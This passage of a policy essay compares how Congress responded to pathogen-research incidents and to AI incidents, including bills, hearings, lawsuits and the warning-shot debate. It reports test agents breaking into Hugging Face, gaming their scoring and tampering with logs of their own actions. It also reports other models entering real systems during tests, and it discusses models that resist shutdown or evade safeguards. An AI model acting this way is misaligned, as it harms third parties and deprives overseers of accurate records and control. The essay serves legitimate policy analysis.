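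However, the Fink committee was treating dangerous experiments as a manageable risk in those same years, so the country held two views of pathogens at once. Congress saw a threat in the people who might obtain them, while scientists and officials saw a risk in the research.

### Agencies that act first

A more mundane explanation is that Congress legislates when nobody else can do the job, and that quick action by an agency makes a law seem unnecessary. The responses to the H5N1 papers and the 2014 mishaps fit this explanation, as does the tightening of security after the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the anthrax sender. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* shows that the programme asked in October 2011 for comments on dividing its list by level of risk and published the final rule a year later.

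This explanation predicts the legal form of a response better than the other two. Each body tended to use the tools it already had. NIH attached conditions to grants, CDC and the Department of Agriculture wrote rules for select agents, China's cabinet issued a decree, and the Justice Department asked Congress for new crimes.

But agencies reduce the pressure for a law more than the need for one, because grant conditions don't cover most privately funded research. The executive branch itself asked for a statute in 1977 because of that gap.

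Legislators may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to how fast an agency moves. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* called it an open question which agencies should carry out any new mandates. It also warned that tighter controls could put American industry at a disadvantage and hinder work with foreign scientists.

The three explanations are partly compatible because each works best for a different question. A threatening image helps determine who takes charge of an issue and how harsh they want to be. The powers of whoever takes charge then shape the response, as they did when terrorism brought in prosecutors.

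The 2025 policy change is the best test of the combined explanation so far, because the administration saw the research as a threat and also controlled the grants. It imposed a severe funding ban and has not obtained a statute. This supports the explanation, but the same outcome would be expected if the obstacle were simply that any stand-alone bill is hard to get through the Senate.

### How much can six cases show?

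Six conditions that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, but the table has only six rows. With so few cases, a condition can match the outcomes by chance. There are 15 ways to choose two triggers out of six, so a condition present in two at random has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two that led to the terrorism statutes. Among six independent conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about one in three. The real conditions are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but it is a good reason not to read much into the neat pattern in the hostile intent column.

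This objection weakens the negative findings much less. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that deaths always lead to a statute, however few cases there are. Deaths could still make a statute more likely, but six cases are too few to show by how much.

A harder problem is that the conditions occur together. Both 1995 and 2001 had a hostile attack, a legislative vehicle and little resistance from scientists. The two triggers are also not independent, because the PATRIOT Act addressed a gap that the 1996 law had left.

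Cases outside the table are more useful here because they separate some of the conditions. In 1999, scientists supported a proposal that no agency could act on alone, but there had been no recent attack on the scale of 2001. In the Ivins case, there had been an attack, but the agencies already had the powers they needed. Neither case produced a new statute, which gives some support to the idea that a strong law needs both a public attack and a lack of agency power, though the cases differ in other ways too.

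Dates can also rule out some explanations without comparing cases. For example, the date of the Justice Department's draft ruled out the anthrax letters as the explanation for section 817.

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which laws passed, and this can bias the entries, because a bill looks "ready" once Congress has passed it. Birkland admits a similar problem with his own theory, which explains attention only after the fact. Entries for deaths, attacks and dated drafts are fairly reliable, since an observer could have recorded them at the time, but judgments about organised opposition and the powers of agencies are less so.

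Changing either of two doubtful entries would change the findings. If section 361 would have allowed the health department to regulate transfers in 1995, Congress legislated even though an agency could have acted, so a lack of agency power is not necessary for a statute. If the 2022 section counts as a full statute, hostile intent is not necessary. Deaths would still not be enough in either case, because those in Chicago and San Francisco led to no statute.

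The table is also biased because it starts from alarming events and so leaves out laws that passed without one. When Congress passed the 1989 law against holding germs as weapons, it was carrying out American commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention, not responding to an attack. The law is further evidence that Congress acts readily against hostile use, and it shows that a federal statute on pathogens can pass before anyone has died.

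## Have AI incidents so far followed the same pattern?

AI incidents have mostly followed the same pattern. Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes, where the victims were easy to identify and the harm was intentional. By early December 2026, it had passed no law in response to incidents in which AI systems broke into companies' computers during tests but injured nobody. However, California and the European Union have passed broad AI laws without a disaster prompting them, which has rarely happened with pathogen research.

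| Event | Who was harmed | What followed | Did the proposal exist before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | The girls in the pictures | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | No, senators introduced it in June 2024 |
| Teenage suicides linked to chatbots, 2024 and 2025 | The teenagers and their families | State laws in New York and California, 2025 | California's bill came after one widely reported death and before another |
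| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | One company, with no injuries | Hearings, lawsuits, bills and perhaps a voluntary accord | Mostly yes |
| Intrusions by Anthropic, Meta and Google models, disclosed in summer 2026 | Several companies, with no injuries | No separate rule | Not applicable |
| No disaster | Nobody in particular | EU AI Act, 2024, and California's SB 53, 2025 | Not applicable |

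### A break-in that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. That September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

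Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and they wanted to make those answers look legitimate. Many news reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions.

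OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' role in the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on the 21st.

The break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event better than most laboratory exposures do. It was sudden and revealed the possibility of worse harm. Politicians and the public also learned who was responsible at about the same time, whereas Texas A&M had kept an infection quiet for a year. But the break-in lacked a community of victims. The injured party was a technology company, and no patients, customers or neighbours went to Congress to describe what had happened to them.

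Similar incidents soon came to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a case of its own to CNN in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

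Kingdon and O'Donovan would expect a run of incidents like this to matter more than a single incident. Some legislators did treat these incidents as a series. On 6 August Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the continuing hacks made it more urgent to pass his bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). However, the companies could present each case as a fault they had found and were repairing. OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring and was isolating its test systems better, much as CDC answered Congress in 2014 by listing measures already under way.

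### Bills that were already waiting

Two House bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility. It would be easy to conclude that the break-in had produced them, but most of the ideas were older:

- **2 June.** President Trump signed an executive order that led to a framework for voluntary government review of new models before release. By August the administration had finished the framework but had not published it, according to Fortune (2026).
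- **4 June.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- **25 June.** PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a bill to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities.
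- **13 July.** This is the date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The attack was then at its height, but Hugging Face had not yet disclosed it.

Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill on testing models before release. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that he planned to give a speech about AI on 21 July, which turned out to be the day OpenAI admitted its part.

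The Next Web wrote that the timing of the Kill Switch Act was "not a coincidence". Its sponsors probably did choose when to introduce it because of the break-in, but the date on the draft shows that they did not write it for that reason. They also cited researchers' discovery in June of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Section 817 of the PATRIOT Act had a similar history.

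The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would amend the Homeland Security Act, which Congress passed the year after September 11. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Next Web reports that the grounds for stepping in would include a model resisting shutdown, pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

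This law probably would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, but a kill switch only helps if someone knows to use it, and OpenAI didn't know until a week after the worst of the attack. The bill also exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions. OpenAI's test began as something like that, and lawyers could argue about when that changed.

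The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, addresses the problem more directly. It would set requirements for independent audits, risk management and incident reports that depend on the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This bill was not new either. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

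The clearest change the break-in itself produced was a proposed amendment to the FRONTIER Act. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). So the incident seems to have added urgency to several existing proposals and prompted new content for one of them.

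### "If you break it, you pay for it"

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear.

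Hawley wanted developers to be liable for the damage their systems do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that negligence and product liability law might already apply, but that criminal law fits autonomous systems badly because prosecutors traditionally have to prove that a person intended the harm. He suggested strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met those conditions.

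Ohm's point about intent also helps explain why the hearing did not lead quickly to a law. The terrorism statutes were aimed at people who wanted to kill. The agents at OpenAI did deceive and conceal, but no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. The people a statute would restrain also run some of the country's most valuable companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety group Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots", which implies that the serious damage has yet to happen.

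The main objection at the hearing was competition with China. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who co-sponsored the Risky Research Review Act, said legislators were "between a rock and a hard place", since the United States could fall behind if it slowed down alone. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents run loose in its own economy. Gallego's argument is a good one against the idea that China will have no rules, but it does less to answer Peters, who was worried about whether China would accept the *same* limits.

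Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the problem of incidents that nobody reports. Congress learned as much as it did about Hugging Face because OpenAI invited outsiders in and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Painter (2026) argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators to have much deeper access, including permission to run the models involved and interview staff. No law gives investigators that access, so the company responsible still decides how much outsiders see, as Texas A&M and CDC largely did with their own accidents.

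### An accord and two lawsuits

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

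The accord is voluntary, so it belongs near the bottom of the seven-step scale, at about step two. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

There is no direct evidence that the break-in caused the accord. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, and better controls and outside audits are a natural response to a company losing track of its own agents. But the administration had chosen voluntary review in June, before the incidents, and the House bills had made audits a familiar idea by the end of July. The incidents probably made it harder for a company to refuse to sign, though this is a guess based on the timing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a more general reason at the White House, to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

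After the H5N1 papers and the mishaps of 2014, the executive branch could attach conditions to grants or stop paying them. AI companies fund their own models, so the White House had much less to withhold, but it did have export controls. Fortune reports that five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach" to overseeing advanced AI and cited an export-control directive the Commerce Department issued on 12 June. The directive seems to have been a response to the discovery about Fable 5's safeguards. If so, it resembles the Dutch government's use of export law on Ron Fouchier's manuscript.

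The lawsuits are much more clearly linked to the break-in. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access. It asked for an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, but no money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The state sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

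A court could bind OpenAI before Congress passes anything, but it would be deciding one company's case under laws written for human hackers and ordinary products. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" before the rules became clear.

### Victims with names

Sexual deepfakes took a different course. In October 2023 a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of several girls in his class, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and spread the pictures on Snapchat. Berry's family spent about nine months trying to get them removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat.

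Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The bill passed the Senate that December but stalled in the House. In 2025 the Senate passed it again without objection, the House followed by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

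Most of the conditions that led to the terrorism statutes were present. The perpetrators had set out to humiliate their victims, and such people have no association to testify for them. Prosecutors needed a new federal offence, which no agency could create on its own. The Act also had a powerful backer, Melania Trump, who campaigned for it. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, but only two House members voted against the Act.

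The Act differs from the pathogen record in one respect, which is that it passed as a separate bill, whereas every pathogen provision since 1996 had needed a larger one. Negotiators had put the Act into a large spending bill in December 2024, but it was dropped when that bill collapsed. A proposal therefore doesn't always need a larger bill to pass, at least when almost nobody is willing to vote against it.

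Public awareness of the problem grew out of many cases, not a single focusing event. They included the pictures from Aledo and the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that millions of people saw in January 2024. Eventually, a legislator could assume that voters had heard of the problem.

The suicides linked to chatbots are harder to fit to the pattern. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death. The suits blame the companies' design choices, and OpenAI has denied responsibility.

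New York acted first, in May 2025, by including safeguards for AI companions in its state budget, a bill that has to pass. California's SB 243 became law in October. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, had introduced it in January, after the Florida lawsuit and before the Californian teenager's death. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many such chatbots away from minors.

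Nobody claims that the companies wanted these children to die, so states can pass a law without a hostile attacker. The deaths of two laboratory workers, in 2009 and 2012, had led to no statute. The difference is probably that the researchers died doing specialised jobs, whereas millions of parents had children who used the same products, and the families were ready to testify. Parents are a community of interest in Birkland's sense even when they live far apart.

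Congress found the subject more difficult. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (March 2026) reported that Republicans disagreed over whether to make platforms liable for harm to children or to rely on transparency and parental controls. The states acted while federal politicians were still arguing, as Cambridge and its neighbours had done in the 1970s.

### Laws without a disaster

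The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates others according to risk, and allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The policy window opened in the politics stream in 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking the presidency of the European Commission, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published a proposal in April 2021, well behind that schedule but a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

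ChatGPT did change the contents. After its release in November 2022, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered. The release was closer to what Kingdon called a powerful symbol, since it harmed nobody in the way an oil spill does. His broad definition of a focusing event explains more here than Birkland's narrow one.

California's SB 53 grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm in some circumstances. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. They published their report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, reworked SB 53 to follow much of it. The new version relied on published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic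 endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The policy stream mattered most here. The veto left behind a detailed proposal, an organised group of supporters and a governor who had said he wanted a better version. The Senate also helped in July 2025 by voting 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which might have stopped California from acting.

The absence of a disaster may have made SB 53 milder. The law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe, and it might apply to the agents at OpenAI. Companies would not have to report an escape that hurts nobody and involves no deception, although most of the incidents they disclosed in 2026 were near misses of this kind.

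These two laws weaken any claim that governments regulate AI only after people are hurt. They are weaker evidence about Congress, because the Commission has staff whose job is to draft laws, and one party controls California's legislature and governorship. Congress has also had bills on advanced AI ready, but has so far passed none of them.

### Where the federal bills stand

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The House did pass a bill that week on who pays for the electricity that data centres use. Electricity costs affect voters directly through their monthly bills, whereas very few voters have an account with Hugging Face. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs as the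 only thing Congress could plausibly finish before the November elections.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill before the elections "would be impossible", and that the weeks after them did not look much better. Senate negotiators were also drafting a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Pre-emption of state laws helped to kill the recombinant DNA bills in 1978, and it could do the same here because California and New York now have AI laws to defend.

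No major bill on advanced AI appears to have had a floor vote in either chamber by early December, and all of them expire with this Congress on 3 January. It is too soon to conclude that the break-in failed as a focusing event. Only 137 days had passed between OpenAI's admission and 5 December. The Bioterrorism Act became law 251 days after the news of the first anthrax case, and Birkland allowed two years for an event's effects to appear.

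Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how AI incidents affect legislative attention, as DeLeo and colleagues did for disease outbreaks. Such a study would be hard to do well because interest in AI was rising quickly before July 2026, so any increase in bills and hearings after the break-in would include growth that was coming anyway. Dated drafts of bills are better evidence, and they suggest that the break-in affected the timing of bills more than their contents.

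The next policy window may come from the elections rather than from an incident. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. If Congress passes a law in 2027, separating the incidents' influence from the election's will be as hard as it was for the 2025 order on pathogen research.

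## What does the pathogen record predict for future AI incidents?

If AI follows the pathogen record, most incidents over the next few years will lead to repairs, promises and hearings, and a deliberate attack is the event most likely to produce a strong federal statute. The table lists four predictions about the US federal government based on this pattern. Each covers the two years after an event becomes public, the period Birkland used, and the numbers refer to the seven-step scale.

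| Incident | Closest pathogen case | Predicted response | What would count against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming paper or evaluation | H5N1 papers, 2011 | Developers delay or limit a release, and agencies issue advice or guidelines (2–3) | A statute that penalises developers | Fairly high |
| Contained failure in a test | Laboratory exposures and the mishaps of 2014 | Repairs, hearings and voluntary standards (1–3) | A statute with binding rules for tests | Moderate |
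| Deliberate attack using AI that kills people | Attacks of 1995 and 2001 | A statute (7) inside a larger bill, mostly about access and users | No statute, or one that mainly limits what developers may build | Moderate |
| Large harm with a disputed cause | COVID-19 | Money for relief and defence, but no strong law on developers | A statute that restricts developers | Fairly low |

The confidence levels are judgements, not calculations. Only two shocks support the third prediction, and only one supports the fourth.

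### Evaluations, escapes and confusing disasters

An alarming result persuades few people who doubted the danger. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their most important disagreement was about whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

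Experts may also disagree about what a result means, as the NSABB's members did about Ron Fouchier's virus. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, gives an AI example in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. When an Anthropic experiment found deceptive behaviour that many safety researchers had said would justify stopping everything, they argued over whether it was really the red line they had imagined. Attention could last longer if a company holds back a model, as the journals held back the H5N1 manuscripts, because people will keep arguing while there is still a release to decide on.

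The prediction about contained failures is already being tested. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. A similar cluster of mishaps in 2014 led to a funding pause, but this time the government had no grants to withhold. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, so the prediction's two-year window ends in July 2028. If Congress passes binding rules for tests before then, the 2026 election may be much of the reason, but the prediction should still count as wrong, because otherwise no outcome could disprove it.

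Elmore imagines a harm with a disputed cause, in which an AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a firmware update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, similarly argues that if someone started a pandemic with a pathogen designed with AI's help, the pathogen might look natural.

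Uncertainty about who was responsible for an incident doesn't prevent a law when the same remedy makes sense regardless, as it did after the anthrax letters. The fourth prediction therefore applies mainly when people who disagree about the cause also want different remedies, for example when some want safer hospital software and others want limits on AI development.

### After an attack, a law about users

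The terrorism statutes controlled who could hold certain organisms and left approved scientists mostly free to choose their experiments. If AI legislation follows this precedent, most of its burden will come from rules on access and misuse rather than limits on research. Rules on access and misuse might require identity checks for the most capable systems, create new crimes, and restrict who can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Limits on research would cap the size of new models or forbid developers to give them certain abilities.

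Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, fear this outcome. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might then say the real danger was AI in "the wrong hands" and they needed to hurry to build better defences.

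*Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts much the same after an attack on critical infrastructure. People would blame the attacker, especially if it were a hostile state, and turn to AI for defence. The public would also have to feel the effects. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security world. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, did no physical damage but caused shortages and panic buying, and the White House became directly involved.

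If the weapon in an AI incident were a pathogen, Congress might hardly regulate AI. It already has a bill before it on companies that sell genetic material, and passing that would be an obvious response.

The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, suggests when the prediction might fail. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes the study in a list of events that activists used to argue for controls on technology. The public learned of it in 1972, and it contributed to the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards for research on people at institutions with federal funding. The law dealt with research because researchers had done the harm. If an attacker were a developer's own employee, or a company had ignored clear warnings, Congress might similarly regulate how companies build AI.

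### The argument about warning shots

People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether a smaller disaster would bring regulation, and some expect that it would. The blogger titotal argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that faulty AI systems will probably misbehave before a highly capable one succeeds, and could frighten countries into cooperating. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University expects a more gradual effect. In IAPP's *AI risks are here*, Whitehead points to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicts that more incidents will lead to more regulation if companies are slow to reduce the risks.

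Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, they would not manage the harder job of restraining AI. He had told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. By 2022 he thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

The United States has since stopped funding the most dangerous experiments, but doing so took more than six years, and privately funded work remains unrestricted. Soares was too pessimistic about whether policy would change, but roughly right that any change would be slow and partial. However, COVID-19 is a poor guide to how policy would respond to an event with a clear cause. Commenters on his post cited the response to September 11, and the terrorism statutes support their argument.

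Elmore thinks a disaster can't replace campaigning, because a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The pathogen record supports her on the need for preparation, but it suggests that the people who most need preparing may be a few officials and legislators. Hardly any voters in 2001 can have had a view on the unlicensed possession of plague, but the Justice Department had one, and it had a draft ready. Public opinion would probably matter more for a law that a rich industry opposed.

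In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to the term "warning shot" as "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people define it as whatever event would convince them. Gwern defines it as an event in which nothing bad has happened yet, so anyone can dismiss it as a bug. When Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users in 2023, people responded with jokes and memes while Microsoft patched the system. By contrast, one definition that AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe.

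Birkland's idea of a *potential* focusing event avoids most of the circularity because it separates the event from the attention it later draws. The predictions in the table make the same separation. Gwern's practical worry that a near miss will look trivial remains, and it is one reason the table predicts so little response to a contained failure.

The machine learning researcher David Scott Krueger, in *Warning Shots: A Theory*, doubts that a disaster is necessary to create the political will to stop AI. He thinks concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and that job losses could create that will. He considers Chernobyl and September 11 poor comparisons because politicians could mostly wait for such disasters safely, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. He points out that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

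Krueger is right that concern can grow without a disaster. Recombinant DNA had injured nobody when Congress considered more than a dozen bills on it. But that concern faded within about two years, once the experts who had raised the alarm became less worried. The nuclear example also complicates the argument, because fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain how fear could fail to slow a race. In its model, the leader and the follower would suffer the same loss in a disaster. That loss cancels out when a player compares racing with waiting, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of it changes little. A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's will even speed up. The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. A warning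 shot could still work if it is severe enough to make governments impose liability, which would change what each player stands to lose.

### How AI differs from pathogen research

Private companies fund most frontier AI, so the government has few grants to attach conditions to, which suggests weaker responses to minor incidents. After a major incident, private funding suggests a stronger response, because agencies would have fewer means of acting alone and Congress has tended to legislate when nobody else could act. The AI industry would also resist harder than pathogen researchers. Soares contrasts the "half-a-dozen researchers" behind gain-of-function work with the enormous economic forces behind AI.

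Far more people also use AI than live near any laboratory. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the number who have used general-purpose systems in the billions. When one of these products hurts people, the victims and their families vote, which makes a law more likely. The table leaves out this kind of harm because no pathogen trigger resembles it, although it has already led to state laws on chatbots. But users would be annoyed to lose something they rely on every day, so legislators will probably prefer age limits, warnings and safety features to taking a product away.

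State legislatures raise the chance of binding rules after incidents for which the table predicts little action by Congress. Their effect on Congress is harder to judge. Companies facing different state laws have a reason to ask for a single national one, as universities did in the 1970s, and this could lead to a federal statute without a disaster. It could also lead to another deadlock over pre-emption.

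AI incidents are also disclosed differently from laboratory exposures. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes yearly totals without naming laboratories, while several AI companies have described their own failures in detail within weeks or months. Publicly known AI incidents can therefore accumulate much faster. However, a company that discloses an incident also chooses how to describe it and usually announces the fixes at the same time. Self-disclosure probably leads to more hearings but not many more statutes, and companies may become less open if disclosures lead to lawsuits.

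All four predictions are less certain because AI changes so quickly. Anthrax is about as dangerous now as it was in 2001, but an AI system that nobody worried about last year may have a much more capable successor today. Dozens of incidents could happen within two years. They might reinforce each other, as the mishaps of 2014 did, or people might get used to them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a warning has to come early enough for governments to act on it. Five years passed between the NSABB's 2007 proposal and the first policy based on it, which would be a very long time in AI.

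An event only loosely connected with AI might matter more than any of these. AI Impacts credits mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep with turning Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although neither involved such crops. The European Union ended up with a de facto moratorium on the crops.

### Drafting the law beforehand

The best-supported way to prepare is to draft legislation before an incident. The Justice Department had worked out most of the offences in its bill by 1999, so it could send Congress a draft eight days after September 11. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost nobody is working on how to respond to an AI warning shot, especially an ambiguous one. That seems too pessimistic about legislation, since Congress already has several AI bills. The criticism is fairer when applied to an attack,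 because the best-known of those bills regulate developers, and the pathogen record suggests that after an attack legislators will ask who should have access to the technology.

A rushed law tends to fit the last event, or what people assume about it. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the PATRIOT Act's ban on felons and fugitives would not have stopped the anthrax letters. If a terrorist used a commercial chatbot in an attack, Congress might require companies to verify their customers. That requirement would not address models that anyone can download, or agents that attack a company without human instruction.

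Drafting a policy before an incident does not guarantee that it will fit the incident better. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some American officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used September 11 to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. They cite this as a precedent for using a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned. Anyone who thinks the Iraq war was a mistake could equally take it as a warning about people who have an agenda and are waiting for an event to advance it.

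Drafters can avoid some of the danger by testing a bill against several kinds of attack, letting an agency update the technical thresholds, and giving the law an expiry date, as Burke Zimmerman did in his two-year recombinant DNA bill. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recommends flexible rules that change as information about incidents comes in. Drafters would also need to put the text in a larger bill, because every pathogen provision passed since 1996 was part of one.

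### Reporting near misses

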